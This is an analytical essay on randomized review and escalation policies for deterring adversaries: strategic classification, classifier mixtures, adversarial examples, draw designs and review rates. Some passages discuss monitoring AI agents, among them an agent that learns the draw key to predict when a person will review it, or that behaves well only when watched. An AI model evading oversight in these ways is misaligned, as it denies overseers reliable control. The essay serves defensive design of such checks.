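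With one person at each value, that effort adds up to 1, so the efficiency of the rule is 0.99. A random rule does slightly better if it accepts nobody up to 48, people at 49 with probability one-third, people at 50 with probability two-thirds, and everyone from 51 up. Each extra point is then worth exactly the effort it takes, so nobody raises their score. The rule makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, for an efficiency of about 0.993. The bar at 52 makes no mistakes, so the random rule is more efficient only because efficiency also counts the effort of qualified people.

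Braverman and Garg prove a general version. If the cost of changing features is never negative, looking less qualified is free, and a direct change costs no more than the same change made in stages, then some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change their features.

The proof converts any rule into one that nobody games. For each person, it finds the change that gives the best result and subtracts the effort of making that change from the chance of acceptance it brings. The new rule accepts the person, unchanged, with the probability that remains. It accepts unqualified people no more often than the old rule did. It may accept qualified people less often, but the drop is never larger than the effort they save, so efficiency can't fall. The same conversion turns the threshold into the gradual rise from 0.8 in the table.

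This proof gives equal weight to a unit of honest people's effort and a unit of accuracy. Braverman and Garg note that the theorem fails if effort counts for less, and another of their examples counts only accuracy. It divides people into three equal groups. The first is unqualified and can pass for the second without effort. The second and third are qualified, and looking like the third takes an effort of 0.9. The decision-maker accepts people who look like the third group, rejects those who look like the second, and accepts those who look like the first with probability 0.1. The second group makes the effort to look like the third. The first group doesn't, because its chance of acceptance would rise by only 0.9, which is no more than the effort required.

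The accuracy is about 0.97, compared with at most 0.66 for any rule under which a better feature never lowers the chance of acceptance. But achieving it takes great effort from a third of the population, and the efficiency is only about 0.67. An account-support operator who copied this rule would treat some honest customers worse than thieves until they produced evidence that was hard to get, and many would probably leave.

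The best possible efficiency never falls when disguise becomes harder, because the chance of review can then differ more between neighbouring scores. An operator can therefore improve efficiency without extra reviews by basing the risk score on signals that are hard to fake, such as years of ordinary use. The random rule still works only if the decision-maker commits to following it.

### Mixing two classifiers

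An operator can make the chance of review rise gradually by drawing a new threshold at random for each request. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of review rises from 0 to 100% as the risk score goes from 0.5 to 0.9, a slope of 2.5.

A single score doesn't show that different people have different things to fake. One thief has the victim's phone but is in the wrong country, and another is next door to the victim but has an unfamiliar phone. Each would need some effort to look like the other. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the cost functions Hardt and colleagues assume rule this out, because they require that changing between any two descriptions of a person take no effort in at least one direction. The paper calls this unrealistic.

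Geary and Gouk drop the assumption and study a mixture of any two classifiers, in which each decision uses one of the two, picked at random with equal probability. They identify three ways that mixing makes disguise less successful. Suppose acceptance is worth 1.

- **Dilution.** Someone whom both classifiers reject could afford to fool either of them, but fooling both isn't worth the extra cost. This person fools one and gets in half the time instead of every time.
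- **Deterrence.** Fooling one classifier costs 0.6, and fooling both costs more than 1. The person would pay 0.6 for certain acceptance but not for a 50% chance, and so does nothing.
- **Settling.** One classifier already accepts the person, who therefore has a 50% chance. Fooling the other costs 0.6 and would add only 0.5, so the person leaves things as they are.

The same effects hold back qualified people whom at least one classifier rejects. Mixing therefore helps when the people it holds back are mostly unqualified. Geary and Gouk recommend pairing accurate classifiers that people would have to fool in different ways.

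Their first illustration places a cluster of unqualified people on a line between two clusters of qualified people. A fixed threshold on one side of the unqualified cluster lets all the unqualified people pass as qualified and rejects most of the qualified people on the far side, giving an error rate of 0.61. An equal mixture of thresholds on either side lowers this to 0.50, because each unqualified person can get past only one of them. The example only shows how dilution works. The mixture isn't a useful classifier, because half the people are qualified and accepting everyone would also give an error rate of 0.50.

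The second illustration is more convincing. A ring of unqualified people surrounds a ball of qualified ones, and each classifier's boundary is a parabola that the designer can rotate around the centre. Any single parabola has an error rate of 0.43. Choosing at random between two parabolas at well-chosen angles lowers the error rate to 0.34, because some people in the ring can move far enough to cross one boundary but not both.

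In the tests on fraud, credit and housing data, Geary and Gouk drew the trees from a pool of nearly optimal ones, so both trees in a mixture were accurate, but neither had to be the best. On the fraud data, the two trees' error rates added up to 0.07 more than twice the best single tree's error rate. Mixing them cut the total by 0.33, for a net gain of 0.26, or 0.13 per decision. Geary and Gouk chose each pair from a random sample of 2,000 candidates, so better pairs may exist.

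The gains appeared only at intermediate disguise costs, where people can fool one tree but not both. At much higher costs nobody attempts a disguise, and at much lower costs everyone can fool both trees. At one disguise cost on the credit data, the mixture did slightly worse than the single tree. An operator would therefore need at least a rough estimate of disguise costs before choosing a mixture. Geary and Gouk assume that the operator knows these costs and that they are the same for everyone.

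Geary and Gouk found little benefit from using more than two trees. When they tried every combination from a pool of 30, two trees did much better than one, but adding more helped only modestly on the fraud data and sometimes made results worse on the other two datasets. This finding doesn't carry over to a single risk score, where the review rate needs many thresholds to rise gradually. An equal mixture of two thresholds would make the rate jump from 0 to 50% at the lower one, and adversaries scoring just above it would still find a disguise worthwhile.

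All these tests compared the mixture with the best single tree from the same pool. An operator with two classifiers could also run both and escalate when either raises an alarm, or only when both do. Research on a related problem has examined whether a random choice is better than a fixed combination.

### When disguise is free up to a limit

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The usual model is a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains exactly what the defender loses. The adversary may change any input by up to a fixed amount.

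Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices if the adversary incurs a small penalty for each change. The best attack moves only the inputs close to the classifier's boundary, either up to it or across it. The defender's best reply is to reclassify the strip those inputs came from. The attack is then aimed at the wrong boundary, so the adversary needs a new attack. Without the penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the adversary pushes every input towards the boundary, even when this achieves nothing, and the defender has no effective reply. Pinot and colleagues also prove that randomly mixing any fixed classifier with the best reply to the attack on it, in suitable proportions, gives a better worst-case result than the fixed classifier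 alone.

The adversary can randomize too. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that when both sides randomize, some pair of mixed strategies always comes as close to equilibrium as one likes. An exact equilibrium exists under further technical conditions, and always when the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers. The proof doesn't show how to find one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, give an algorithm for classifiers with continuously adjustable settings and prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of it converges to an equilibrium.

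Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit of randomizing with three points on a line. Half the inputs sit at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half are split evenly between −1 and +1 and belong to class +1. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. One classifier assigns class +1 only on the far left, and another only on the far right. Under attack, each is wrong every time. Choosing between them at random with equal odds lowers the error rate to three-quarters, because the adversary has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0.

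However, a classifier that always answered −1 would be wrong only half the time. The operator gets this same classifier by running both classifiers and answering +1 only when both do. The other fixed combination, answering +1 when either does, is wrong every time under attack. The mixture's error rate of three-quarters is the average of these two error rates, so one of the combinations must do at least as well as the mixture.

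Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, when there are two classes, for every random classifier some fixed classifier built from the same parts does at least as well under attack. Randomizing can beat every fixed classifier on a limited list, as Pinot and colleagues found, but the advantage disappears if the defender may also combine the classifiers on the list. With more than two classes, the advantage can remain even then. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct cases where randomizing substantially lowers the best achievable error. This could matter to an operator whose system can refuse a request or ask for more proof, as well as approve or escalate it.

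The two-class theorem and Braverman and Garg's result assume different adversaries, which explains why they seem to contradict each other: Braverman and Garg found random rules that beat every fixed rule with only two classes. In the adversarial-examples game, the adversary uses its allowance however small the chance of success, so randomizing can't discourage it. In strategic classification, people weigh the cost of a disguise against what it gains them, and a random rule reduces the gain. Deterrence and settling both depend on that comparison.

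An operator should therefore ask whether its adversaries must spend money or effort on each disguise, or have a tool that rewrites every request without either. Against such a tool, a good fixed combination of monitors classifies requests at least as accurately as a random choice between them. The theorem covers only accuracy under attack, not review capacity or the possibility that the adversary gives up, so it isn't an argument against random review as a deterrent.

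Cost is another reason to choose between classifiers at random, because running one takes less computing than running both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when this helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two classifiers' error rates under attack, and let m be the share of inputs for which the adversary can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. A random choice beats the better classifier only if m is larger than the difference between e₁ and e₂. The best mixture is then always half and half, with an error rate of

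(e₁ + e₂ − m) / 2

If each classifier is wrong 40% of the time under attack and m is 30%, the mixture is wrong 25% of the time. If the second classifier is instead wrong 80% of the time, m can't exceed the smaller error rate of 40%, so randomly switching to a monitor that weak can't help, however often it is used.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the mixture that Pinot and colleagues built classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a network trained in the usual way to resist attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that two research groups later broke this defence with stronger attacks. It gave unequal weights to a fairly robust network and one that an adversary could always fool, which makes the condition on m hard to meet and helps explain the failure. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own training method produces random mixtures about as robust as the leading fixed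 defences, using a fraction of the computing.

In practice m tends to be small, because a change that fools one network often fools another. Two monitors trained on the same past requests would probably miss many of the same attacks. An operator who wants to alternate between monitors would do better to have one score the login and device and the other score the customer's story.

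## How should the random draw be made when people can try again?

If the account-support system sends a quarter of middle-band requests to a person, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read, each harmful request in that band has a 20% chance of being caught. For an adversary who can keep sending requests, the combined effect of those chances depends on the consequences of being caught and on whether the system makes a new random draw for each request.

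### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose the first catch closes the adversary's account. If each harmful request has a chance c of being caught, the adversary gets an average of (1 − c)/c harmful requests through before the first catch. With c at 0.2, that is 0.8/0.2, or four. But one adversary in five gets nothing through, and about one in nine gets at least ten through.

With a gain of 1 each time and a loss of 4 at the end, this adversary breaks even, just as with a single attempt. In general, the total is worth

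g × (1 − c) / c − L

which is the value of a single attempt divided by c. Dividing by c doesn't change the sign, so the deterrence rate stays the same however often people try, provided that every catch costs them the full L. The operator still has more to lose from setting the rate too low. If each harmful request does 50 units of harm, an undeterred adversary does 200 on average before losing the account.

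If being caught carries no penalty, the adversary resubmits until the draw is favourable. The chance of success is 80% with one try, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. Even if people read every request, and each reviewer independently missed 20% of the harmful ones, the adversary would need only five tries on average to get one through.

Cheap accounts have nearly the same effect. If opening a new one costs the adversary 0.1, each account brings in four units on average before it closes.

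If the adversary is an AI model and the operator withdraws it at the first catch, all its copies together average four successes, rather than four each. But a thousand copies could act while a reviewer is still reading the first suspicious case. A user could likewise send ten more requests during a review, so the operator should pause risky changes from that account until the reviewer decides.

### Fresh and held draws

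A fresh draw decides anew at each submission. A held draw keeps the first decision for the same input or account.

With fresh draws, an adversary can resend a request that a reviewer has blocked, and it may escape review the next time. With held draws, that request goes to a reviewer every time, but a request that escaped review once always will. The terrorist group in *Carnival Booth* relied on this weakness of held draws when it chose members whom the airport had repeatedly failed to flag.

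An asymmetric rule avoids both problems. Once the system selects an input for review, the input stays selected. If the input is not selected, the system draws again the next time someone submits it. The table compares the three rules when an adversary submits the same harmful input 20 times. The review rate is 20%, reviewers recognise every harmful input they read, and a catch blocks the input but carries no other penalty.

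| Rule | Chance that at least one submission gets through | Average number that get through | Average number selected for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Almost 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Held draw | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Asymmetric rule | 80% | About 4 | About 16 |

Fresh draws do badly when the attacker needs only one success, as in taking over an account. Held draws do better there, but they don't help on average when each success adds harm, as with spam. The asymmetric rule does as well as held draws in the first case and cuts the number of successes by three-quarters in the second. It sends more submissions to review, but once a reviewer has refused an input, the system can refuse identical copies without another review.

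The rule needs a way for honest people to leave review. Without one, applying the rule to whole accounts would put 99% of honest accounts under permanent review after 20 requests. Selection should therefore end when a reviewer clears the case. Reviewers will sometimes clear a thief by mistake, but the thief then faces the random draw again.

### Recognising a second attempt

An adversary can defeat the asymmetric rule by changing a few words or opening another account, unless the operator can recognise near-copies and link accounts. When new copies are free, the adversary drops any copy the system selects and tries another. Held draws are then the worst choice, because the adversary needs only 1.25 copies on average to find one that the system will never select. Under the asymmetric rule, each copy still succeeds about four times before the system selects it.

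The random draw works better when it depends on something the adversary can't easily change. For an account takeover, it could depend on the account and the type of change requested, rather than the wording of the request or the sender's identity. A thief who wants a particular account then gets the same decision however they reword the request. The real owner may also have to wait for a reviewer, though they might welcome the review if their account is under attack.

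A thief who will take any account can move on to another victim. To stop this, the operator has to link the attempts through a shared device, payment card or new email address. Links that are too loose would put everyone in an office under review because of one colleague.

### The case against random defences

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) advise designers to avoid randomness in machine-learning defences whenever they can. They studied classifiers that add random noise to an image to disrupt an attacker's changes. If such a classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At 95% per attempt, this falls to about 60% over ten attempts. Lucas and colleagues call this effect of repeated attempts the Nag Factor, a term from research on children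 who keep asking until their parents give in. If the classifier uses the same noise every time, submitting the same image again gives the same result.

Randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. In a test, the version with new noise each time became less accurate than the version with fixed noise as the attacker kept trying. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, the number in the original design.

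Fixed noise corresponds to a held draw, and this result agrees with the table's first column of figures. But the attacker in the paper needs only one success and sends exactly the same image each time, so the comparison doesn't count the harm from reusing an image that has already worked.

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness adds little protection against a single well-made attack. They built fixed-noise versions of three defences, and two were about as robust as the originals. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. Under attack, it classified 67% of images correctly with fixed noise, 83% when alternating between two fixed noise patterns, and 88% with random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. That seems right, but DiffPure clearly gained something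 from variation, since fixing the noise lowered its accuracy by 21 points, which is a large loss.

Their argument about persistence assumes that attempts take little effort and carry no risk. If being caught closes the account, persistence works against the attacker. At a 20% chance of being caught per request, an adversary has only an 11% chance of sending ten harmful requests undetected. The advice therefore applies to escalation mainly where a failed attempt carries no penalty. In those cases, the operator should avoid making a plain fresh draw for each attempt and should show reviewers the earlier refusal with any resubmitted request. Otherwise the adversary can keep trying until a more lenient reviewer picks it up.

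### Review rates that rise with suspicion

An operator can also review accounts more often when they behave oddly. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, model this for companies that customers pay to run a large AI model. A company could save money by secretly running a smaller model, so each company puts up a cryptocurrency deposit, and auditors rerun some queries at random. A company that fails an audit loses part of its deposit.

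The usual safety check covers one query at a time. Suppose auditors rerun 10% of queries and a failed audit costs 20% of a deposit of 100. The expected penalty for cheating is 2, which is enough to deter a company that would save 2. After one failed audit, though, the deposit is 80 and the expected penalty is 1.6, so the company gains by cheating if it still saves 2.

Shang and colleagues prove that a system can pass the one-query check and still reward constant cheating. They estimate the extra profit at 1.5% to 8% for three existing systems. The problem disappears if a company that fails an audit loses its whole deposit and the relationship ends, much like closing an account. But honest companies sometimes fail audits, and they would face the same penalty.

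Their alternative keeps a suspicion score for each company, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

new suspicion = (1 − λ) × old suspicion + λ × latest warning signal

audit rate = baseline + β × suspicion, up to a maximum of 1

The warning signal runs from 0 to 1 and combines unusual patterns in the answers, changes in response time and disagreement with other companies. The number λ sets how fast old signals fade. At 0.02, half the suspicion is gone after about 35 rounds without a signal. β sets how strongly suspicion raises the audit rate.

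In one calculation, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cuts the baseline audit rate needed for deterrence from 0.370 to 0.145. A company that always cheats has an average signal of 0.45 in this model, so it still faces an audit rate of 0.145 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.37. An honest company faces less than half that rate.

This saving depends on a test case with a deliberately tiny deposit, and it disappears at the larger deposits that existing systems use. It also assumes a company that cheats all the time. In the same model, a company that cheats on a tenth of its queries produces an average signal of about 0.14, which leads to an audit rate of about 22%. At that rate, the paper's condition for deterrence gives a penalty well below what the company saves by cheating. In simulations with similarly weak penalties, the most profitable company that cheated at a steady rate still earned 6.2% more than an honest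 one, compared with 13.6% more when the audit rate did not depend on suspicion.

The signals also have to be hard to avoid. Shang and colleagues measured them on nine pairs of open AI models, and in every pair the signal rose with the amount of cheating. They acknowledge that if a cheaper model matched the promised one on every signal, the audit rate would stay at the baseline. Similarly, a thief who convincingly imitated an account's owner would face only the baseline review rate, so an account-support operator should be cautious about lowering that rate in reliance on suspicion scores.

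Adversaries may also drop a bad record by starting again under a new name. In Shang and colleagues' model, new companies begin with a slightly poor reputation, which makes their penalties heavier until they have passed some audits. This makes a new name less attractive, but honest newcomers face the heavier penalties too.

### Why staff should not make the draw

People who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, report on interviews and a survey of security directors at places such as stadiums. At one venue, a supervisor was supposed to pick lanes at random for extra screening by switching on a red light, but more often the lanes were chosen in rotation.

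Other venues check every *n*th visitor. Kantor and Roberts explain how three people could get around this. One goes through first and counts the visitors between checks, and the other two swap places in the queue so the one with the weapon is never the *n*th. Staff may also skip someone who looks harmless, and one director said counting visitors had led to unintentional profiling. Kantor and Roberts quote a director who would prefer an automated draw. Similarly, a reviewer who picks "random" cases from a queue would probably favour the short or interesting ones.

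Even a perfect draw can leave some people unchecked for years. Kantor and Roberts describe a US federal agency that recommended repeating background checks on a random tenth of employees every year. The agency inferred that everyone would have a new check within ten years. But each employee has a 90% chance of avoiding the check each year, so about 35% (0.9¹⁰) would still not have had one after ten years.

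The agency could keep the fresh draws and guarantee a check for anyone who has gone too long without one. This is better than drawing only from people it hasn't yet checked, because then anyone checked recently would know they were safe for years.

### A draw nobody can predict

A computer can make the draw by applying a cryptographic function to a secret key and an identifier for the case. The function produces a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the system escalates the case if the number is below the review rate. This is a held draw because the same key and identifier always give the same number. Adding a new serial number to the input for each submission makes it a fresh draw. For the asymmetric rule, the system also keeps a list of the cases it has already selected.

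Network engineers use a similar method to choose which packets (small units of internet traffic) to inspect. *Techniques for IP Packet Selection* (Zseby, 2009), an internet standard, explains why the key and the choice of function both matter. If the function has no secret key, an attacker can run it too. The attacker may not know which results lead to selection, but can make any number of packets that share one result. The network then selects all of them or none, so a single trial shows the attacker whether the whole set will be selected.

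A secret key doesn't give enough protection if the function is weak. For one simple family of functions, an attacker who has seen the outcomes of about 2/p trials, where p is the selection rate, can construct packets that all get the same outcome. At a rate of 20%, that takes about ten trials. The standard still specifies a weaker function because strong ones took 7 to 10 times as long and network equipment has to process packets very fast. An operator with 10,000 requests a day can easily run a strong one.

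With any selection function, an attacker can also resend a packet that escaped selection before. Zseby recommends changing the key at least as fast as attackers can learn the outcomes. An escalation system that draws again after every pass already deals with this. The key should also be inaccessible to any AI agent under review, since an agent with the key could work out which of its actions will go to a person.

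### A draw anyone can check

A secret key protects the draw from adversaries, but it also prevents users from checking whether the operator drew at random. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a draw that outsiders can check afterwards. Its example is an airport where the Transportation Security Administration searches a random 5% of passengers.

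1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number R and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope in public view. Nobody can read the number, and the TSA can't change it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q.
3. The TSA adds R and Q to get the day's secret key, K.
4. Each passenger gives a name, N. A public function S(K, N) answers "yes" for about 5% of names, and the TSA searches those passengers.
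5. At the end of the day, the TSA opens the envelope. Anyone can now add R and Q and recompute their own result.

Passengers can't predict the result because they don't know R, and the TSA can't manipulate it because it committed to R before the dice roll. Officials could still ignore the result and search someone they disliked, but that person could prove the next day that the draw hadn't selected them.

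Readers of the post pointed out a weakness in held draws. A terrorist group could send a harmless man called John Smith and, if nobody searched him, send a second John Smith with a weapon. The author replied that the "name" should be unique and outside the passenger's control, and that the TSA could include the time in the draw or always search people who came back the same day. Another reader objected that the TSA could shift the recorded time by a few seconds to get the result it wanted, or falsely claim that someone had been through before.

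An AI operator could reduce this problem by numbering submissions in the order they arrive and publishing a commitment to the log. The review rate depends on the risk score, so the operator would also have to commit to each score before the draw. Otherwise it could raise a score afterwards to justify a review.

A checkable draw also helps the operator keep its promise to continue reviewing cases even when reviews find nothing, because outsiders would notice if the system stopped selecting cases at the announced rate. But they couldn't tell from the draw whether a reviewer had read those cases carefully.

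### When the adversary may learn the result

The adversary shouldn't learn the result of the draw until it is too late to cancel the request. If users can cancel when they see that a request is waiting for a person, an adversary can keep a harmful request from ever reaching a reviewer. If each submission gets a new draw and the review rate is 25%, the adversary needs 1.33 submissions on average to find one that the system handles alone. At a review rate of 90%, the average is ten.

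Physical checks often have rules against backing out. *Criminal Law—No Right to Revoke and Avoid Search* discusses *United States v. Aukai*, a 2007 appeals court decision which held that passengers can't avoid an airport search by withdrawing consent once screening is under way. US rules reproduced by FindLaw forbid employers to give drivers advance notice of random drug and alcohol tests. Drivers must go to the test site as soon as they learn they have been selected.

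If someone cancels a request after it has been selected for review, an escalation system can still send it to the reviewer and keep it on the list of selected cases. Honest people also cancel requests when they get tired of waiting, so a cancellation alone shouldn't lead to a penalty.

For an AI agent, the draw should come after the agent proposes an action, so that the agent can't behave well only when a person will review it.

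### Whether to publish the rate

The rate of random testing can be public while each draw stays unpredictable, as in workplace drug testing. Under one federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the minimum rate rises from 25% to 50% of covered employees a year if at least 1% of random tests come back positive. Everyone has an equal chance at each selection, so an employee tested in January is as likely as anyone else to be picked in February. Guidance from the FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, describes deterrence as the main purpose of such tests.

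If the review rates are high enough to deter abuse, publishing them lets adversaries learn this without probing. If the operator has too few reviewers to reach those rates, publishing the actual rates would show adversaries that abuse is worthwhile, and secrecy may help until adversaries pool their probing results.

The operator can publish a minimum review rate instead of an exact one, as the drug-testing rule does. For example, the operator could promise to review at least a quarter of all email address changes, while keeping the risk score secret and reviewing suspicious accounts more often.

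## When is a fixed threshold the better rule?

A fixed threshold makes the best use of reviewers when nobody reacts to it. It can also be the better rule when adversaries do react, depending on how many reviewers the operator has, how much harm one successful attack does, what adversaries lose when they fail, and whether the operator will keep running random checks that find nothing.

### When reviewers can read everything that matters

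In the account-support example, the middle and high bands hold 1,000 requests a day. An operator who can review 1,000 requests a day can read all of them and let the system handle the low band, where a successful request is worth only 0.1 to a thief. Random review could deter abuse in all three bands with 599 reviews, but only if the operator has estimated the thieves' payoffs correctly. At a review rate of 25%, a thief who values a successful middle-band request at 1.1 instead of 1 will send it. If a person reads every request and has a 20% chance of missing an abusive one, the thief has to value success at more than 16 for the request to be worth the risk. An operator with enough reviewers can therefore rely much less on guesses about thieves' payoffs.

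A fixed threshold is the better rule only if the requests below it are actually harmless. If thieves can make a serious request look unsuspicious, they will avoid review no matter how many people check the requests above the threshold. A threshold based on what a request would do is harder to evade than one based on how suspicious it looks, because a thief who wants to replace an account's email address has to ask for that change.

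### When one miss is too costly

A review rate below one deters people who weigh the risk. Some harmful requests come from people who don't, such as a vengeful former partner, or from an AI agent that has malfunctioned. Suppose a share q of the requests to delete an account are harmful whatever the review rate. Each does harm H, and a review costs c. At review rate r, the operator's average loss per request is

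r × c + q × H × (1 − r × d)

This changes by the same amount with every extra review, so the best rate is either the lowest one that deters everybody else or 100%. Reviewing everything is better when q × d × H is larger than c.

Suppose one deletion request in 10,000 is harmful in this way, and a wrongful deletion does 100,000 units of harm because nobody can recover the account. A review counts as 1 unit on the same scale and detects 80% of harmful requests, as before.

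| Policy | Cost of reviews | Remaining harm | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a random 25% | 0.25 | 8 | 8.25 |
| Review every request | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Have two people review every request | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Even a second reviewer is worthwhile here, provided the two don't tend to miss the same requests. Adding a third isn't worthwhile because it would raise the total to 3.08.

The harm is this large because the deletion can't be undone. If the operator kept deleted accounts for a month so that owners could restore them, the harm might fall to 1,000. Random review would then cost about 0.33 per request, compared with about 1.02 for full review. An operator that can make an action reversible may therefore need far fewer reviewers.

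### When a caught adversary loses nothing

If an adversary loses nothing by failing, no review rate will deter them. Reviews then help only by blocking harm, so the operator should review the requests where doing so blocks the most harm.

Suppose automated scripts send 20 harmful requests a day in the high band and eight in the middle band, whatever the operator does. Each request does 50 units of harm. A review prevents an average of 4 units in the high band and 0.4 in the middle band. With 300 reviews a day, a fixed threshold prevents 840 units of harm. Reviewing 61% of the high band and 22% of the middle band, the rates that equalised the thief's payoffs in the earlier example, prevents only about 560.

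Scripts that adapt are harder to handle. If they can choose their band, they will pick one the threshold leaves unreviewed and gain 1 each time. With no penalty, the best random rates for 300 reviews lower that gain only to 0.89, compared with 0.11 when a caught adversary loses 4. Free retries then remove most of that small reduction. Neither rule works well here, so the operator should first find a way to penalize failed attempts.

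### When there are too few checks to go round

Suppose the operator has only 104 reviews a day for the 800 middle-band requests. Spreading these evenly gives a review rate of 13%, about half the deterrence rate. A harmful request is still worth 0.48 to the attacker, so everyone willing to abuse the service does so. If they send 40 harmful requests a day, reviewers catch about four and the other 36 get through.

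The operator could instead announce that it will review 26% of requests from one half of accounts and none from the other half. If each half sends equally many requests, this takes the same 104 reviews. Abuse from the reviewed half is no longer worthwhile for attackers, and 20 harmful requests a day get through instead of 36.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, made this argument about exams, using speeding drivers as a metaphor. Students who know exactly what an exam will cover may ignore everything else. But students who find learning hard may not study at all for an exam that could cover anything, because each hour of study is unlikely to raise their score. Lazear concludes that incentives for these students should be concentrated by announcing what the exam will require.

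The advantage disappears if the would-be abusers in the reviewed half can get accounts in the other half. All 40 harmful requests then get through, which is worse than spreading the reviews evenly.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out when concentrating checks is the best policy. In its smallest example, the police can check 50 of 100 people. Half the people would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can't tell them apart. Half of the crime-prone people have blue eyes and half have brown, and the same is true of the others. If the police check people at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked. That deters nobody, so 50 people commit crimes. If the police instead check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit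 crimes. Eye colour has nothing to do with crime here, but people know their own and can't change it.

In the general model, each person gains some amount from a crime and is penalized if the police check them. If each increase in the chance of a check deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone at the same rate. If each increase deters more people than the one before over some range, the police may do better to divide people arbitrarily into two groups, checking one at a rate below that range and the other at a rate above it. They never need a third group. When the police get more officers, they should enlarge the heavily checked group and leave both rates as they were.

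Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear for considering only policies under which one group gets no checks at all. A low rate of checks is often better than none. Suppose 50 of 100 people give up crime once the chance of a check reaches 5%, and the other 50 only once it reaches 50%. Every check catches a criminal, and the police can make 20 checks.

| Policy | Crimes |
|---|---|
| Check everyone at 20% | 50 |
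| Check 40 people at 50% and nobody else | 60 |
| Check about 33 people at 50% and the rest at 5% | About 33 |

Concentration also looks worse when a check prevents the harm as well as punishing the offender. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), an earlier draft, gives the example of illegal guns, which police confiscate when they find them. The aim is then to minimise undetected crime. Suppose people's gains from crime are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty is 1, and the police can check half the population. If everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, half the people commit crimes and the police miss half of those, so undetected crime is 25%. If the police always check one half and never the other, everyone in the unchecked half commits a crime and no one in the checked half does, so total crime is the same but undetected crime is 50%.

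Escalation resembles the gun example because a reviewer who recognises a harmful request blocks it. Concentrating reviews therefore makes sense only when spreading them would leave review rates well below the level that deters people, as with the 104 reviews.

### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues applied their model to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced some radar checks through newspapers, radio and the internet, and made others without notice. An announcement gave a section of road and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic or the exact place. The researchers estimated that drivers had a 20% to 24% chance of passing a radar machine during an announced check and a 1% to 2% chance at other times.

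Announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5.0% to 15.5% on the A10, 8.0% to 18.7% on the A14 and 1.9% to 8.6% on the R4, depending on the statistical model. These are relative reductions in an already small share, which on the A14 fell from about 5% to about 4.5%. Although the chance of a check rose more than tenfold, at least four in five speeders kept speeding.

The police also behaved much as the model predicts. Their budget, which limited the number of tickets they could issue, more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. They increased the number of announced checks from 66 to 337 a year, while the chance of meeting a radar machine during each check stayed about the same.

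Few drivers had a good way to avoid the checks. The alternative route was a country road with lower speed limits and traffic lights. Slowing down by 20 km/h on the motorway added only about three minutes over a 40 km section, so it was rarely worth travelling hours earlier or later.

The data are good evidence that announced checks deter some drivers, but weaker evidence that concentrating checks works better than spreading them out, because the police never tried spreading the same number of checks evenly. Only two rates were in use, so the researchers also couldn't see whether the crime curve has the steep stretch their argument depends on.

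A thief who will take any account can switch targets much more easily online. An operator that announces which accounts it reviews most should expect such thieves to choose the others.

### When the operator won't keep its promise

At a 26% review rate, reviewers read 208 middle-band requests a day. If the deterrent works, they will read nearly 19,000 in three months without catching a thief.

Random checks can become less effective even if no manager cuts them. Reviewers who never find anything may start approving requests after a glance. If their detection rate halves, the review rate needed to deter thieves doubles to 50%. The operator still records a 26% review rate, but thieves now profit from sending harmful requests. Reviews of high-score requests are easier to sustain because reviewers keep finding abuse.

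The inspection game gives a rough estimate of how much a lapse in random review matters. The operator loses 0.26 per request when it reviews 26% of requests at random, and 1 per request when it reviews all of them. If the checks stop and abusers notice at once, the operator loses 50 per request, because every request in that example comes from someone who will abuse the system whenever they expect to gain from it. Random review is therefore worse than full review if the checks lapse for more than about five days a year. If only one request in ten comes from a potential abuser, the limit rises to about eight weeks.

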